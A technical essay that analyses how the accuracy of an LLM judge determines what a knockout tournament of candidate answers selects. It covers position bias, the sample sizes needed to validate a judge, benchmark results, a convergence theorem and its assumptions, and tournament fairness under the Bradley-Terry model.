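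Chen and colleagues tested whether their estimates were useful on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. With two models used as both generator and judge, a knockout of 64 candidates raised accuracy over all questions from 45% to 55%. They then kept only the questions that had both right and wrong candidates and an estimated p_comp above 0.5, and ran new tournaments on those. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. They attribute the remaining errors to the estimate being only a proxy for the true p_comp, and accuracy moved closer to 100% when they raised the cut-off to 0.6 or 0.7. Running new tournaments avoided the circularity of picking questions on which the judge happened to do well and then reporting the same verdicts.

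Norman and colleagues propose a shorter checklist for any judge, which is to correct for chance agreement, swap the order of the responses, repeat each verdict at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one for preference and one for correctness. They also warn against accepting high repeatability without checking position bias. Their list is sensible for a judge that will rank models. For a judge that will choose answers, it omits the two most important steps, testing on the actual generator's candidates and reporting results for each problem separately.

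### Position bias and showing both orders

If the correct candidate always comes first, a judge that always picks the first response scores 100%. The RewardBench data list the preferred response first in every pair. Norman and colleagues randomised the order within each pair before testing their judges on these data.

Showing each pair in both orders removes the problem, but the results can be scored in several ways. The simplest is to average the two verdicts, so a pair counts as half right if the judge is right in only one order. A stricter rule counts a pair as right only if both verdicts are right. The threshold of one half applies to the average. Under the strict rule, a judge that tosses a coin each time scores 25% and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero, although both have an average accuracy of 50%.

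In Guan and Du's tournament, the judge compares each pair of candidates in both orders. If the two verdicts agree, the preferred candidate wins, and if they disagree, the winner is chosen at random. With a single judge, the correct candidate's probability of winning is the average of its probabilities in the two orders, because one verdict is right and the other wrong whenever they disagree. Asking the judge once, in a random order, gives the same expected accuracy with half as many queries. The second query therefore doesn't improve accuracy by itself, but it shows which verdicts depended on the order.

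A fixed position bias pulls a competent judge's accuracy towards 50% but not below it, because averaging over both orders shrinks the gap between two candidates without reversing it. The loss can still be severe. For example, a judge with an underlying accuracy of 80% that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has an accuracy of only 64% averaged over both orders.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the rate at which the first response wins. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences, the bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Order often had a larger effect on harder pairs. When the order changed, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark that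 tests correctness. GPT-4o-mini changed 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

A position bias measured on one generator's answers may not apply to another's. In Guan and Du's experiments, GPT-5-mini picked the first solution 35% of the time when it compared GPT-5.2's solutions to problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), but 68% of the time when it compared Qwen3-8B's solutions to the same problems. Across their five tasks, the rate was 32–36% for GPT-5.2's solutions and 46–68% for Qwen3-8B's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, was closer to neutral at 43–49%. A correction based on GPT-5.2's solutions would favour the first solution, so it would have increased GPT-5-mini's bias on Qwen3-8B's HMMT solutions.

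### How many labelled pairs are needed

A small sample can easily make a guesser look competent or a competent judge look like a guesser. The usual test limits the first error to 5% and gives a judge of a stated accuracy q an 80% chance of passing. With a one-sided test, the number of independent mixed pairs this takes is about

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5))².

| True accuracy | Independent mixed pairs |
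|---|---|
| 0.55 | 616 |
| 0.60 | 153 |
| 0.70 | 37 |
| 0.80 | 15 |

If a judge's accuracy is half as far from 50%, distinguishing it from chance takes about four times as many pairs. Showing a pair in both orders doesn't turn it into two independent pairs, and asking the same question ten times doesn't add independent pairs either, because judges tend to repeat their answers.

Published studies sometimes choose their judge on much less evidence. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) compared two judges on 20 pairs from a maths dataset. GLM-5.1 matched 14 of the labels and GPT-5.5 matched 10, and the paper ruled out GPT-5.5 as its main judge because of that score. A judge with a true accuracy of 0.60 would get 10 or fewer right out of 20 about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 27–73% for GPT-5.5 and 46–88% for GLM-5.1, so neither judge has clearly passed or failed.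 On the other three datasets, GPT-5.5 did better than GLM-5.1 on one and equally well on two.

Pairs that share a problem are not independent, so the standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per problem and ρ is the correlation between results on the same problem. Suppose a judge has an accuracy of 0.8 on half the problems and 0.4 on the other half. Its average accuracy is 0.60, the variance between problems is 0.04, and ρ is 0.04/(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.17. With ten pairs per problem the multiplier is 2.5, so the 153 pairs become about 380, taken from 38 problems. If the aim is to estimate average accuracy, it's better to spread the pairs over many problems, with a few pairs each.

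Testing competence on a single problem is harder. To get 153 fully independent mixed pairs, an evaluator needs 153 different correct solutions, which takes about 765 attempts if a fifth of them are correct. Testing a judge with an accuracy of 0.8 takes only about 75 attempts. With smaller samples, the accuracy measured on each problem is very noisy. Suppose a judge has an accuracy of 0.60 on every problem and the evaluator has 12 verdicts for each. Even if those verdicts are independent, the judge will get half or fewer right on about a third of the problems. Sampling alone can therefore produce a wide spread of results, and the evaluator should subtract the variance expected from it before concluding that the judge fails on some problems.

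No sample can prove Assumption 2.1, because the assumption covers every solution the generator might write. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs were bad, up to 1% of all pairs could still be bad at 95% confidence. This bound also requires enough verdicts on each pair to tell whether it was bad.

### What current judges achieve

Guan and Du measured accuracy on the kind of pairs that a tournament actually contains. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5-mini to judge solutions by GPT-5.2. The problems were from two mathematics competitions (the AIME and HMMT), from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and from a test of legal chess moves. In mixed matches, the correct solution won this often:

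| Problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro solutions | GPT-5.2 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 89.5% | 85.6% |
| HMMT | 85.2% | 82.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| Legal chess moves | 92.3% | 87.9% |

These figures are encouraging, particularly because each judge was weaker than the model it judged. But a vote among Guan and Du's aspect prompts decided each match, so the figures are not values of q. If a vote of five independent prompts is right 78.4% of the time, a single prompt is right about 66% of the time. Real prompts share some errors, which reduces the benefit of voting, so the single-prompt figure is probably between 66% and 78.4%. The results are also averages over each set of problems and don't show how many problems had an accuracy below one half.

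JudgeBench has 350 pairs with objective labels, so researchers can use it to compare many judges on the same material. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested several 2026 models on it, showing them each pair of responses in both orders. Alongside ordinary language models, he included 14 "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers without writing text.

| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy |
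|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% |
| d1-ultra, the best decision model | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% |
| Kev-4B, the weakest decision model | 66.6% |

With 350 independent pairs, any accuracy above about 54.4% is significantly better than guessing, so all these judges are competent on average. But a judge can be competent on average and still do no better than guessing on some pairs. If its accuracy is one half or less on some share of pairs, its average falls below 100% by at least half that share, even if it is perfect on the rest. A judge with average accuracy q can therefore do no better than guessing on at most 2(1 − q) of pairs. That is 11% for Opus 5.5, 31% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 60% for Haiku 5.5. The true shares may be much smaller, but Haiku could have an average of 70%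 and still do no better than guessing on most pairs.

Reasoning before the verdict added nearly nine points for GPT-5.6 and raised the small model Qwen3.5-4B from 65.6% to 84.0%, though Subramanian ran the reasoning version in only one order. Decision models could make up most of the gap when GPT-5.6 first wrote a reference answer for each problem and they checked which response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 then reached 90.3–93.4%. However, a wrong reference affects every match on that problem, so the errors are likely to be concentrated on particular problems, which the average doesn't show.

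A judge's rank on a test of preference is a poor guide to its rank on a test of correctness. Among the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where its accuracy was 66%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 96% on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so the results probably understate what some of those models can do. Judges' scores differ less on more subjective material. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tested open-weight judges on 11,765 pairs with reference labels, and the strongest 2026 models, such as Kimi K3 and Gemma 4 31B, matched only about 72% of the labels.

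Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa instead of raw accuracy. When there are two possible verdicts and each is correct equally often, kappa is 2q − 1, so it is positive exactly when the accuracy q is above one half. They report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement with three equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while their kappa includes them. For a mixed pair, where a tie is never the right answer, plain accuracy in both orders is easier to interpret.

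### Why ranking models is easier than choosing an answer

Average competence may be enough to rank models. Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Correct Looks Better* on five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, collected answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark, and had a judge compare pairs of answers without seeing the correct answer. They then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts and compared the resulting ranking with the models' true accuracy.

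With the small model gpt-oss-20b as judge, the two rankings disagreed on only 6–9% of model pairs on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, SimpleQA, they disagreed on 20%. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions, and the judge could answer only 4.9% of them. When the same judge instead marked each answer right or wrong, the disagreement was 38%. A judge that can't answer a question can evidently still get some information from comparing answers to it. But two other weak judges, phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B, did much worse on SimpleQA, so weak judges can't be relied on to do this. Remeli and Hardt removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. This made the task somewhat easier, but putting them back on one benchmark changed the agreement only slightly.

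A short calculation explains why a mediocre judge can succeed here. Let models X and Y answer correctly with probabilities a_X and a_Y, independently of each other on any given problem. Suppose the judge splits its verdicts evenly when both are right or both are wrong. X's win rate is then

1/2 + (a_X − a_Y)(q − 1/2).

If the judge's accuracy differs between problems but is unrelated to where X has its advantage, q can be the average accuracy. Given enough verdicts, the better model wins more comparisons whenever that average is above one half, but the number of verdicts needed can be large. If X is right 60% of the time, Y is right 50% of the time and the judge's accuracy is 0.6, X's expected win rate is only 51%, and it takes about 15,000 independent verdicts to distinguish this from a tie. At an accuracy of 0.8, it takes about 1,700.

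The condition about X's advantage is necessary. Suppose the judge has an accuracy of 0.4 on half the problems and 0.8 on the other half, an average of 0.6. X is 50 percentage points more accurate than Y on the first half and 30 points less accurate on the second. X is then 10 points more accurate overall, but it wins only 43% of comparisons.

A signal that has little to do with correctness also helped Remeli and Hardt's judges rank models. In almost 58% of their comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet a ranking fitted to only these pairs still agreed fairly well with true accuracy. Part of the reason was that less accurate models often failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves, which made the judge less likely to choose their answers. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one of two answers, the effect on the judge's choice was large if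 both were right or both wrong, but statistically indistinguishable from zero if only one was right. A trait that distinguishes good models from bad ones helps to rank models but is much less useful for choosing between a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

A judge's accuracy of 0.8 on other problems doesn't help a user who needs the answer to one problem on which its accuracy is 0.4. More matches on that problem only give the judge more chances to eliminate a correct candidate. The user can't measure this accuracy directly, because anyone who could label the candidates would already have the answer. The closest substitute is the share of similar, labelled problems on which the judge was right more than half the time, which becomes less reliable the less those problems resemble the new one.

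## How judge accuracy decides what a knockout tournament selects

A user can rarely measure a judge's accuracy on the problem at hand, but can use simple algebra to work out how any given accuracy would affect a knockout tournament. Suppose that each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose also that the draw is random, that one verdict decides each match, and that the judge has the same accuracy, q, in every match between a correct and an incorrect candidate.

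### The one-round rule

A match can pair two correct candidates, two incorrect ones, or one of each.

- Two correct candidates meet with probability p², and the winner is correct.
- Two incorrect candidates meet with probability (1 − p)², and the winner is incorrect.
- A correct and an incorrect candidate meet with probability 2p(1 − p), and the winner is correct with probability q.

The correct share among the winners is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)q. Since p² equals p − p(1 − p), this is the same as

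p_next = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p).

Unless the candidates are certain to be all correct or all incorrect, p(1 − p) is positive, so the sign of the change depends only on 2q − 1. The correct share rises if q is above 1/2, stays the same if q is exactly 1/2, and falls if q is below 1/2.

The threshold is the same for every p. A judge can help even if it is right less often than the generator, because a random pick from a mixed pair is correct half the time whatever p is. If the generator gets a problem right 90% of the time, a judge with q = 0.6 raises the correct share to 91.8% in one round. The size of the change does depend on p and is largest at p = 1/2. With q = 0.6, one round adds 5 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 0.2 points at p = 0.01.

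Verdicts between two incorrect candidates don't affect the rule. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which the generator writes a correct solution, A, with probability 0.2 and two incorrect ones, B and C, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. B does much better than A against C, the most common solution, but the correct share still follows the rule with p = 0.2 and q = 0.6.

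### The running example solved

A tournament with eight candidates has three rounds, and the rule applies once in each. Starting from p_0 = 0.2, the judge with q = 0.6 gives 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.232 after the first round, 0.232 + 0.2 × 0.232 × 0.768 = 0.268 after the second, and 0.307 after the third. The table adds a perfect judge to the original four judges.

| Judge accuracy q | Before any match | After round 1 | After round 2 | Tournament winner |
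|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.268 | 0.307 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 0.421 | 0.567 |
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.832 |

The judges with q = 0.6 and q = 0.8 select a winner that is more likely to be correct than a random candidate, while the judge with q = 0.4 selects one that is less likely to be correct. With the perfect judge, a correct candidate can lose only to another correct one, so the winner is correct whenever at least one of the eight candidates is, which has a probability of 83%.

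A judge that gets two out of five mixed matches wrong (q = 0.6) can still do better than random selection, even though a candidate has to win three times in a row. If exactly one of the eight candidates is correct, it wins the tournament with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. This is low, but a random pick would find it only 12.5% of the time, which equals 0.5³, the chance of winning three coin tosses. Having to win three matches therefore reduces the correct candidate's chances even more with a coin-tossing judge than with one with q = 0.6.

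A perfect judge would raise the probability of a correct answer by 63 points, from 20% to 83%. The judge with q = 0.8 achieves 58% of this gain and the one with q = 0.6 only 17%, so a judge above the threshold may still improve the result too little to be worth using.

When judge accuracy is below the threshold, adding candidates makes a correct winner less likely. With 64 candidates instead of eight, about 13 are correct on average and at least one almost certainly is, but the judge with q = 0.4 would select a correct winner only 6.4% of the time.

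### How quickly the correct share changes

When correct candidates are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, and the rule simplifies to

p_next ≈ 2qp.

When correct candidates are rare, almost every one meets an incorrect candidate and survives with probability q. Since half of all candidates survive, each round multiplies the correct share by q/(1/2) = 2q, which is 1.2 for q = 0.6 and 1.6 for q = 0.8. Even a perfect judge at most doubles the share in a round. If the generator is right 1% of the time, a tournament of eight candidates with q = 0.6 raises this to only 1.7%.

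When incorrect candidates are rare, the same argument applies to them. They survive mixed matches with probability 1 − q, so

1 − p_next ≈ 2(1 − q)(1 − p).

Each round multiplies the error rate by about 0.8 for q = 0.6 and by about 0.4 for q = 0.8.

Between these extremes, the odds of being correct, p/(1 − p), are easier to follow. For a judge above the threshold, each round multiplies the odds by a number between 2q and 1/(2(1 − q)). For q = 0.6 these limits are 1.2 and 1.25, so the odds grow at a nearly constant rate. Raising p from 20% to 90% multiplies the odds by 36, from 0.25 to 9. The limits imply that this takes between 17 and 20 rounds, and applying the rule repeatedly gives 18.

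Each extra round doubles the number of candidates, so r rounds need N = 2^r of them. Once errors are rare, the probability of failure is roughly proportional to (2(1 − q))^r, which is the same as

N^(−α), where α = −log₂(2(1 − q)).

This is a power law, with exponent α = 0.32 for q = 0.6 and 1.32 for q = 0.8. Reducing failures tenfold takes about 5.7 times as many candidates when q = 0.8 and about 1,300 times as many when q = 0.6. For a perfect judge the approximation gives zero, but the exact rule squares the error rate each round, so the failure rate is (1 − p_0)^N, which falls exponentially with N.

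The next table gives the smallest power-of-two bracket size that reaches a given probability of a correct winner when p_0 is 0.2.

| Judge accuracy q | Candidates for 50% | Candidates for 90% | Candidates for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 256 | 262,144 | about 537 million |
| 0.7 | 16 | 512 | 16,384 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 32 | 64 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 16 | 32 |

When a judge is only slightly better than chance, adding candidates is an impractical way to reach high reliability, even though the probability of success tends to 100% in theory. The money is usually better spent on making each match more accurate, for instance by taking several verdicts. At q = 0.8 or above, a bracket of ordinary size can raise reliability substantially, provided that accuracy does not fall in the later rounds.

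### Theorem 2.4 and its proof

Chen and colleagues turn the rule into a guarantee. Their Theorem 2.4 requires Assumption 2.1, which makes the judge better than chance on every mixed pair, and a number of candidates that is a power of two. Let p_0 be the generator's probability of writing a correct solution, and let q be a lower limit, above 1/2, on the accuracy of any mixed match. If each match has K verdicts, q refers to their majority. The theorem's first part is that every round satisfies

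p_next ≥ p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p).

The second part is that the winner's probability of being correct tends to 1 as N grows. For any δ between 0 and 1/2, it is at least 1 − δ when

log₂ N ≥ ln(1/(2p_0)) / ln(1/2 + q) + ln(1/(2δ)) / (−ln(3/2 − q)).

The first term is zero if p_0 is at least 1/2. K can stay fixed, so the number of verdicts per match doesn't have to grow with N. The proof follows.

1. Apply the one-round argument to a match. Since q is now a lower limit on accuracy, the equals sign becomes "at least".
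2. While p is below 1/2, 1 − p is above 1/2. The rule then gives p_next > (1/2 + q)p, so the correct share grows by at least a fixed factor each round. The first term in the formula is the number of rounds it needs to reach 1/2.
3. Once p is 1/2 or more, the rule gives 1 − p_next ≤ (3/2 − q)(1 − p). The error rate shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round, and the second term is the number of rounds it needs to fall from 1/2 to δ.

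The number of rounds, log₂ N, grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), so δ and N are related by a power law. The bound overestimates the rounds needed because each stage of the proof uses the slowest growth that could occur anywhere in that stage. For p_0 = 0.2, q = 0.6 and a target of 90%, it gives 25 rounds, or about 34 million candidates, while the exact rule gives 18 rounds, or 262,144 candidates. For q = 0.8, it gives 512 candidates instead of 64. The formula proves that success is possible, but applying the one-round rule directly is a better way to choose N.

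### Where the proof uses independence

The first step squares p to get the probability that both candidates in a match are correct, which is valid only if the two are independent. In a bracket, the two candidates' earlier matches have no candidates in common, so they are independent in every round if the generator writes all the candidates independently and the judge decides each match independently.

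This separation also makes it easy to extend a tournament. The user can run a bracket of four, run another with four new candidates, and then compare the two winners. Chen and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to one bracket of eight, so the user can keep doubling until time runs out without choosing N in advance. They use the same structure in their experiments. In a tournament of 64, the 32 first-round winners are also the winners of 32 separate tournaments of two, the 16 second-round winners are the winners of 16 tournaments of four, and so on. One large run on a labelled problem therefore shows how the share of correct candidates changes from round to round, although the later figures come from very few matches.

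The candidates are no longer independent when some are copies of others. If four of the eight are paraphrases of the other four, and each is correct exactly when its original is, the tournament contains only four independent attempts. Even a perfect judge then finds a correct answer 59% of the time instead of 83%.

Applying the rule to an average over problems causes a similar error. Suppose the generator is right 40% of the time on half the problems and never right on the rest, so its average is 20%. With eight candidates, a perfect judge finds a correct answer 98% of the time on the first half and never on the second. Its overall success rate is 49%, again well below the 83% that the rule gives for a 20% average. The candidates are independent once the problem is fixed, so the calculation has to treat each problem separately and then average the results.

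### Where the proof uses every pair

The argument also depends on q applying in every round. Candidates that reach a semifinal are not a random sample of the entrants, because the judge has already preferred them to other candidates. Assumption 2.1 requires an accuracy of at least q on every mixed pair, so the first step holds whichever candidates survive.

Without this requirement, the one-round rule still holds exactly if q means the average accuracy over the mixed matches that could occur in that round. That average can cross the threshold during the tournament. Chen and colleagues construct another case in which the generator writes a correct solution A with probability 0.2 and incorrect solutions B and C with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. A beats C 90% of the time but B only 40% of the time, and B and C are evenly matched. In the first round, most incorrect candidates are C, so the judge's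 average accuracy is 77.5%.

With these numbers, the correct share rises to 50% after three rounds and 63% after six. By then, A has eliminated enough of C that most of A's remaining incorrect opponents are B. The judge's average accuracy therefore drops to 46% in the seventh round, and the correct share falls to 61%, then continues to fall towards zero. A tournament with 64 candidates selects a correct answer more often than one with eight, but the rate is only 39% with 4,096 candidates and 18% with 131,072, slightly worse than a random pick. Measuring the judge's accuracy only on random pairs would not reveal this problem.

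A judge that always picks the same winner from the same two solutions has an accuracy of either 0 or 1 on any pair, so it can meet Assumption 2.1, which applies to every pair, only by never making a mistake. Many judges tend to repeat their verdicts, so it's more realistic to treat q as the share of pairs the judge gets right in a given round than as a fixed chance of success on every pair. The threshold is still one half, but a judge isn't guaranteed to stay above it.

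### When candidates differ in quality

Sorting candidates into correct and incorrect is too crude for essays and partly correct solutions. The Bradley-Terry model can describe the tournament instead. Suppose four candidates have strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that each beats the next weaker one with probability 2/3. A random draw produces one of three equally likely brackets. To win the tournament, a candidate must win its first match and then beat the winner of the other match.

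| First-round matches | Probability that 8 wins the tournament | Probability that 1 wins the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 8 v 4 and 2 v 1 | 2/3 × (2/3 × 4/5 + 1/3 × 8/9) = 55.3% | 1/3 × (2/3 × 1/9 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 4.7% |
| 8 v 2 and 4 v 1 | 4/5 × (4/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 8/9) = 56.9% | 1/5 × (4/5 × 1/9 + 1/5 × 1/3) = 3.1% |
| 8 v 1 and 4 v 2 | 8/9 × (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/5) = 63.2% | 1/9 × (2/3 × 1/5 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 2.7% |
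| Average | 58.5% | 3.5% |

In the first row, for example, the best candidate beats the second-best with probability 2/3. If it wins, it meets the candidate with strength 2 with probability 2/3 and the candidate with strength 1 with probability 1/3. The two middle candidates win the tournament 27.1% and 10.9% of the time.

*Random Knockout Tournaments* (Adler, Cao and colleagues, 2016) proves two bounds that these figures can be checked against. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the strongest candidate's chance of winning is at least its share of the total strength, here 8/15 or 53.3%, and the weakest candidate's chance is at most its share, 1/15 or 6.7%. The proof uses each surviving candidate's share of the survivors' total strength. The strongest candidate's expected share never falls from one round to the next. Its final share is 1 if it wins the tournament and 0 if it loses, so the expected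 final share equals its probability of winning.

A candidate's average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent gives a second bound. Later opponents tend to be stronger than a random one, so the chance of winning two rounds is at most the square of that average. The average is 78.5% for the best candidate and 21.5% for the worst, which gives bounds of 61.7% and 4.6%. The calculated values of 58.5% and 3.5% satisfy both this bound and the first.

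### Better candidates and the best candidate

In this bracket a better candidate is always more likely to win than a worse one, but the best candidate still loses more than 40% of the time. A larger bracket can preserve this order and still rarely select the best candidate. Suppose one candidate beats each of the others 80% of the time, and the others are all equal. It wins a bracket of eight with probability 0.8³, or 51%. In a bracket of 1,024 it has to win ten matches, and its chance drops to 11%, though it is still over 100 times more likely to win than a random candidate.

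This is consistent with Theorem 2.4, which requires only that some correct candidate wins. In a large bracket, the many correct candidates can eliminate each other without reducing the chance of a correct winner, but if the single best candidate loses, no other can replace it. In the bracket of four, if the two strongest candidates are both acceptable answers, the winner is acceptable 86% of the time. A knockout is therefore much less likely to give a user the single best response than a correct one.

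*Random Knockout Tournaments* also contains a result similar to the threshold for correct and incorrect candidates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a candidate that would beat a randomly chosen opponent less than half the time has less than a 1/N chance of winning, however the rounds are arranged. A candidate that would beat a random opponent more than half the time can also have less than a 1/N chance. For example, eight candidates could include one that is almost unbeatable, one with a strength of 2 and six with a strength of 1. The candidate with a strength of 2 would beat a random opponent about 57% of the time but almost never win the tournament.

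Improving a rival can slightly help the best candidate. Adler and colleagues give an example with strengths of 2, 1, 1 and 1/100. Raising the weakest candidate's strength to 1/99 increases the best candidate's chance of winning by about three in a million, because the weakest candidate becomes slightly more likely to reach the final, where it is easy to beat. The effect is too small to matter in practice, but it means the proof for random brackets needs more care than the conclusion might suggest.

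### When better candidates are likelier to win

Adler and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a random draw is enough to make a stronger candidate at least as likely as a weaker one to reach any given round and to win the tournament, however many matches each round contains. They credit the result for winning to Chung and Hwang, who proved it in 1978 for brackets of any shape. That result therefore still applies when the number of candidates is not a power of two and some skip a round.

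The arrangement of rounds affects the size of the advantage. When one candidate is stronger than the rest, which are equal, its chance of winning the tournament is highest if the first round removes just enough candidates to leave a power of two and everyone plays in every later round. Its chance is lowest if the tournament plays one randomly drawn match at a time. With eight candidates and an 80% chance of winning each match, the best candidate wins the tournament 51% of the time in the ordinary bracket and 48% in the one-at-a-time version. Both take seven matches, so the ordinary bracket is the better choice.

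*The "No Justice in the Universe" Phenomenon* (Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin, 2018) uses a weaker definition of "better" that needs no scores. Candidate i is at least as good as candidate j if i meets two conditions.

- It beats j at least half the time.
- Against any third candidate, it wins at least as often as j does.

Win probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if the candidates can be put in an order that meets both conditions for every pair. Hegarty and colleagues call a tournament fair if, for every such set of probabilities, a better candidate is at least as likely to win as a worse one. They list two common fair designs, a knockout with a random draw and a league that breaks ties at random. The knockout bracket should also be balanced. If some starting positions require more wins than others, a stronger candidate can be less likely to win than a weaker one, even with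 a random draw, unless the probabilities satisfy a stricter model such as Bradley-Terry.

Seeding can also reverse the order. In 2000 Allen Schwenk published an example with eight players in which standard seeding, which keeps the top players apart until late, gives the second-best player a higher chance of winning than the best. Suppose that candidate 1 has a 55% chance of beating each of candidates 2 to 5, while candidate 2 has a 50% chance of beating each of candidates 3 to 5. Both always beat candidates 6 to 8, and every other pair is even. Candidate 1 is better than candidate 2 by both conditions, but candidate 2 is more likely to win under standard seeding.

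Under standard seeding, each of them is certain to win its first match. Candidate 1 then meets 4 or 5 and reaches the final 55% of the time. Candidate 2 meets either 3, an even match, or 6, an easy win, so it reaches the final 75% of the time. Candidate 1 wins the tournament 30% of the time and candidate 2 wins it 35%. A random draw removes this problem, so a user with rough scores for the candidates has reason to hesitate before using them to seed the bracket.

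All these results define "better" by the judge's own preferences, so a fair tournament will reliably favour incorrect solutions if the judge does. The results don't apply to a judge whose preferences form a cycle.

Treating every candidate equally is not enough to make a design fair either. Hegarty and colleagues give a counterexample with three candidates. The user sets one candidate aside at random and has the judge compare the other two twice. If the same candidate wins both times, it wins the tournament. If the verdicts split, the candidate set aside wins.

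A worse candidate can win the tournament more often than a better one, even though the rules are the same for everyone and losing a match never improves a candidate's chances. Suppose the best candidate always beats the worst, and the other two pairs are even. The best then wins 58% of the time, the middle candidate 17% and the worst 25%. The worst wins whenever it sits out and the other two split their two matches. The middle candidate gains nothing from sitting out, because the best wins both matches against the worst.

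There is a limit to how unfair such a design can be. If three candidates satisfy the two conditions, the rules treat them equally and losing never helps, then the best candidate wins at least a third of the time and the worst at most a third.

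## How a judge falls below chance and how it shows

A judge can do well on average and still make a tournament's results worse as the number of candidates grows. In one example, each candidate is correct with probability 0.6 on every problem, and the judge's accuracy is 0.9 on half of the problems and 0.4 on the other half, an average of 0.65. Applying the one-round rule to each half separately gives these probabilities of a correct winner.

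| Candidates | Problems with q = 0.9 | Problems with q = 0.4 | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 79.2% | 55.2% | 67.2% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 50.3% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 98.0% | 45.3% | 71.6% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 40.3% | 69.9% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 35.5% | 67.7% |

Overall accuracy peaks at eight candidates. At that point only 2% of winners are wrong in the half where the judge is good, so further rounds can add little there, while each one lowers accuracy in the other half by about five percentage points. Overall accuracy tends to 50% as N grows, and with 512 candidates the tournament already does worse than a random pick.

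An evaluator who knew only the average might assume an accuracy of 0.65 on every problem, and would instead expect a correct winner 80% of the time with eight candidates and 88% with 32. The two calculations agree after one round because both halves of the problems start with the same share of correct responses, so a trial with two candidates would not reveal the difference.

### Missing knowledge

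Chen and colleagues ran their knockout on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and a mixture of the two. On engineering questions, accuracy rose substantially with N for all three. On philosophy questions, Llama 3.1 improved more than the other two. They suggest that a judge can compare two engineering solutions step by step, which gives it information that neither solution provides alone. If a philosophy question depends on a fact the judge never learned, comparing the answers adds little, and the judge's accuracy may be close to one half or below it. They offer this as an intuition, and the curves are noisy because there are only 100 questions per subject.

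Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured the link between knowledge and judging more directly by testing 11 models both as solvers and as judges of mixed pairs. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.80 on maths problems, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 on programming tasks. This is a good reason to choose a judge that can solve the problems itself, though a correlation across models doesn't identify the problems on which a given judge will fail.

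A judge that simply couldn't tell which answer was right would pick the right one half the time. Its accuracy falls below half only if something leads it to favor the wrong answer, and a judge that can't tell which answer is right is more easily swayed by other differences between the answers.

### Length and style

Judges can also favour responses for their length or emotional tone, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Suppose a correct solution has a Bradley-Terry score advantage of 0.41, enough to win 60% of the time. If the judge also gives the longer solution a bonus of 0.8, the correct one wins 77% of the time when it is longer and 40% when it is shorter. The average over both cases is 59%, close to the 60% without the bonus. But on a problem where the wrong solutions are always longer, the judge's accuracy is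 40% in every mixed match.

The clearest figures on length concern the ranking of models. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a language model judges responses, with a ranking based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.81 when AlpacaEval used the judge's raw preferences and 0.95 after they were statistically adjusted for length. Part of this gain may have arisen because the human ranking was itself adjusted for style. The result shows that length strongly influenced the judge's verdicts, but not how often it made a judge pick a wrong answer over a right one.

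### The judge's own answers

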